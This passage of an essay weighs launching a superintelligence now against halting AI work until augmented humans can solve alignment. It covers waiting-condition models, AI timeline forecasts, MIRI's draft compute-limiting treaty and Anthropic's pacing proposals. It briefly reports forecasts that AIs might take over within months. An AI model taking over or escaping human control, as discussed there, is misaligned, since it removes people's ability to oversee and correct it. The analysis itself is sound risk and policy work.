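### When waiting is worth it

Let *p* now stand for the chance that a launch today would succeed, and *q* for the chance that a later launch by augmented people would succeed. Let *d* be the chance that others cause a catastrophe during the wait. The later launch can happen only if they don't, so waiting is better when

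(1 − *d*)*q* > *p*.

If *p* is 60% and *q* is 90%, the team should wait as long as *d* is below one third. That limit corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.6% over a 25-year wait, or about 4% over a 10-year wait. If the yearly risk is between those two figures, the team should wait for augmentation that takes 10 years but not for augmentation that takes 25.

The condition assumes that a rival's launch always ends in catastrophe. If such a launch had a 30% chance of going well, the team could accept up to a 50% chance that a rival would launch first. On the other hand, *d* should also include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that a Friendly AI might have prevented.

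The condition also allows only two launch dates, although ordinary researchers would keep working during the wait. Suppose the yearly risk is 2%, and five more years of ordinary research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 60% to 75%. Launching after five years then gives a 68% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% for launching now and 54% for waiting 25 years. A case for a short delay is therefore not enough to justify waiting for augmentation.

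In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or more than 1.5 billion over 25 years, and a Friendly AI might have saved many of them. He assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. On those figures, launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching, unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97%. When he allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. The best delay is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow, and in the most extreme cases never launching is best in his model.

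Bostrom's assumptions make a 25-year wait look bad even if no rival exists. With 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, only about 53% of people alive today would live to see the later launch. Each person's chance of benefiting would be about 48%, against 60% for a launch now. But Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations will give much more weight to avoiding extinction, and Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can be right on that view.

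### How long augmented people would take

A commenter on *New cause area* estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Parents can already choose among embryos, but the expected gain in intelligence is small, and biologists still have to make the stronger methods work. The augmented researchers would then need time to work out how to build friendly AI.

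Benson-Tilsen, writing online as tsvibt (2022), roughly estimates the timing in *The benefit of intervening sooner*. He assumes that augmented people have no chance of solving alignment in the first 20 years after someone develops the augmentation method, and then must complete ten successive stages averaging two years each. On these assumptions, solving alignment takes about 40 years from the invention of the method. If the method is five years away, augmented people would finish in the early 2070s.

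*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AI designed for biotechnology could speed up work on augmentation. Such AI could shorten the laboratory stage, but children would still have to grow up. If AI cut the laboratory work from ten years to one, the plan would still take 41 years instead of 50.

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and researchers who received it might be back at work within a year or two. Finding the treatment could take much longer. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by comparing existing people, but testing a brain treatment requires giving it to volunteers and waiting to see whether they think better. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make someone better at mathematics. If each round of experiments took 18 months, ten rounds would take 15 years. Adult methods still offer the best hope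 of meeting a short deadline, but nobody can say with much confidence that any of them will work.

### How soon AI might arrive

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

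The group's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considered an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November the group expected the harder milestone to arrive before mid-2028, the date Kokotajlo had given in April for the easier one.

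A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the published version, so outsiders can't check it.

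In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, who is usually less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, now thinks AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the fast forecasts rely too heavily on tidy test problems. Real work is messier, according to data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than the AI Futures Project's original scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR investigated,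 so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

Benson-Tilsen also distrusts confident forecasts that AI will arrive soon. In *New cause area* he writes that it doesn't make sense to be more than about 80% sure that AI will arrive within 15 years. Someone who shares his doubts might expect a much later date. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give an 80% chance that general AI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it will come by 2050.

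Different definitions of advanced AI could explain part of the gap between this forecaster and the AI Futures Project, since an AI could take over AI research before it was better than nearly every lawyer and accountant. But they probably wouldn't explain more than 20 years, because superhuman AI researchers should be good at building AI that can do those other jobs. The AI Futures Project also changed its forecast sharply because of a single report, which is a reason not to plan around 2027 alone.

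None of these forecasts is an estimate of *d*, because a powerful AI might turn out to be safe. Suppose half of such AIs would cause a catastrophe. The hypothetical forecaster's figures imply a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, so *d* would be about 20%, and waiting would be better in the 60% and 90% example. If the AI Futures Project is right and somebody is almost certain to build superhuman AI well before 2050, *d* would be close to 50%, and waiting would be worse. At a yearly risk of 1.6%, the most that the example allows for a 25-year wait, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe would reach 50% in about 2069.

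### The value of starting sooner

Benson-Tilsen thinks work on augmentation can still be useful despite short forecasts for AI, because nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it comes late, a few years could decide whether augmented people finish their work in time. In *New cause area* he imagines that extra work on augmentation makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that the catastrophe would have happened between years 40 and 50.

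A simple distribution of dates, with the same risk every year, gives these results:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of lasting 40 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Benefit of finishing ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 3% | 29.6% | 21.8% | 7.8 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

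Benson-Tilsen guesses that the benefit is about one percentage point, which matches the 10% row. At 10%, there is an even chance of a catastrophe within seven years, so his argument holds even on fairly short timelines, though it fails at 20%.

However, someone who expects AI very soon may not believe in a constant yearly risk. They might think there is a 70% chance that the fast forecasters are right and the yearly risk is 30%, and a 30% chance that the forecasters are wrong and it is only 2%. Finishing ten years sooner then reduces the risk by 2.4 percentage points, almost all of it from the case where the forecasters are wrong. Even for someone 95% sure that the forecasters are right, the reduction is still 0.4 points. The reply therefore holds against anyone who admits a reasonable chance that AI will take decades.

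The more detailed model by tsvibt, in which augmented people take 20 years to grow up and research has ten stages, gives smaller numbers. At a yearly risk of 5%, having the method in 5 years reduces the overall risk of catastrophe by just over two percentage points compared with having it in 10 years, and by about four compared with 15. Even with the method in 5 years, augmented people in the model solve alignment before the catastrophe only about 10% of the time.

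The post acknowledges that even this estimate is optimistic. It assumes that augmented people would eventually succeed given enough time, and that a catastrophe is certain unless they do. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the two percentage points become about half a point. The estimate also assumes that work on augmentation doesn't affect when AI arrives, and someone still has to find a way to make the method available five years sooner. Reducing the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point would still be worth a lot of money. But it supports funding augmentation as one project among several, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone should wait for it.

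### Why the halt has to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares don't recommend augmentation while the AI race continues, because they want augmented people to have a good chance of finishing the work. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that augmentation isn't a plan that "can run alongside AI development". Even researchers well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't design and build a safe superintelligence quickly in an arms race, and nobody should expect them to beat the AI industry to superintelligence in six years. The idea is to give many of them years or decades to work on the problem.

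Benson-Tilsen's model supports putting a pause before augmentation. If a pause cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, the chance of augmented people finishing in time would rise from about 10% to about 64%. Getting the augmentation method five years sooner without a pause would raise it only from 8% to 10%. Benson-Tilsen also favors pausing first, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how much augmentation would be worth without a pause.

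The more likely a launch today is to succeed, the more reliable the halt must be. If the chance of success is 60% now and would be 90% after 45 years, waiting makes sense only if the yearly risk stays below about 0.9%. If a launch now has a 5% chance and augmented people would have a 50% chance after the same wait, waiting is better at any yearly risk below about 5%. A pessimist about launching now should therefore accept a less reliable halt than an optimist would. Yudkowsky's 747 comparison was partly a prediction that AI would be ready before augmentation. If he was right, only a halt can reverse that order.

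Yudkowsky and Soares also keep the two proposals politically separate. People who dislike human enhancement can support the halt now and argue later about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it.

### What a halt would involve

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would last until AI development can continue without the risk of extinction and other major dangers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

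The draft treaty would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would monitor any training run that uses more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> and further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. OpenAI used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is more than ten times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

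Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move those clusters to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have roughly that many. At a realistic speed, they would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

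These limits would become less effective over the decades that augmentation requires. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a dangerous AI every two years, it would fall about a million-fold in 40 years. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on faster AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules. One precedent MIRI mentions is a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. Enforcing the research rules would probably be the hardest part, because they would have to cover "Blue" research as well as large training runs.

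Countries could request inspections at short notice, and whistleblowers would have protected channels. If a country or company tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or narrowly targeted military strikes. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence.

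The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the models for the draft, has lasted since 1970, so a treaty can last as long as augmentation would take. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then. The world survived those failures of control, but it wouldn't survive a failure to control superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

### What companies and governments have offered

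In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem behind the letter, which is that a company that slows down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They don't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* supports the request and likewise reads it as preparation for later coordination.

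Governments can hold models back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company that can't release a model may still use it to develop the next one.

Dario Amodei, who took part in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy and now runs Anthropic, went further than the letter in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. He said explicitly that pacing didn't mean halting, and proposed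 first putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian ones.

President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese response called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. China had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips and prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

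Both governments have since done a little more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary White House accord that recommends steps like the embedded evaluators he proposed. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

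Dario Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

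Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much each measure would delay AI. The estimates are very uncertain, but they are tiny compared with the time augmentation needs:

| Measure or plan | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | pushes dangerous capabilities back 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | pushes a superhuman AI researcher back about 2 weeks |
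| A 60 to 90-day wait after every improvement | pushes a superhuman AI researcher back about 2 months, and automation of nearly all office work back 3.5 to 5 months |
| Amodei's hoped-for slowdown | 1 to 2 years |
| Raising enhanced children to do research | 20 to 25 years |
| Solving alignment in tsvibt's model, with the method ready in 5 years | about 45 years |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Lifland likes the waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to cooperate. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is more critical, had compared Amodei's first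 proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that, after reading about the 14-day wait, he should have described the car as slowing only to 85 km/h.

Amodei wants the extra year or two for studying current models, so his plan doesn't need to allow enough time to raise a child. But an advocate of augmentation can count his proposals as partial progress towards a halt of 20 or 45 years only if the proposals make stricter agreements more likely, which they might. MIRI expects countries to start with limited transparency and communication channels, then test ways of verifying each other's claims before they accept binding limits on training. The hotline would be an early step in that sequence, and embedded evaluators could give governments practice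 at checking what AI companies do. The United States and China would still have to agree on the limits, and so far neither government has said it wants any.
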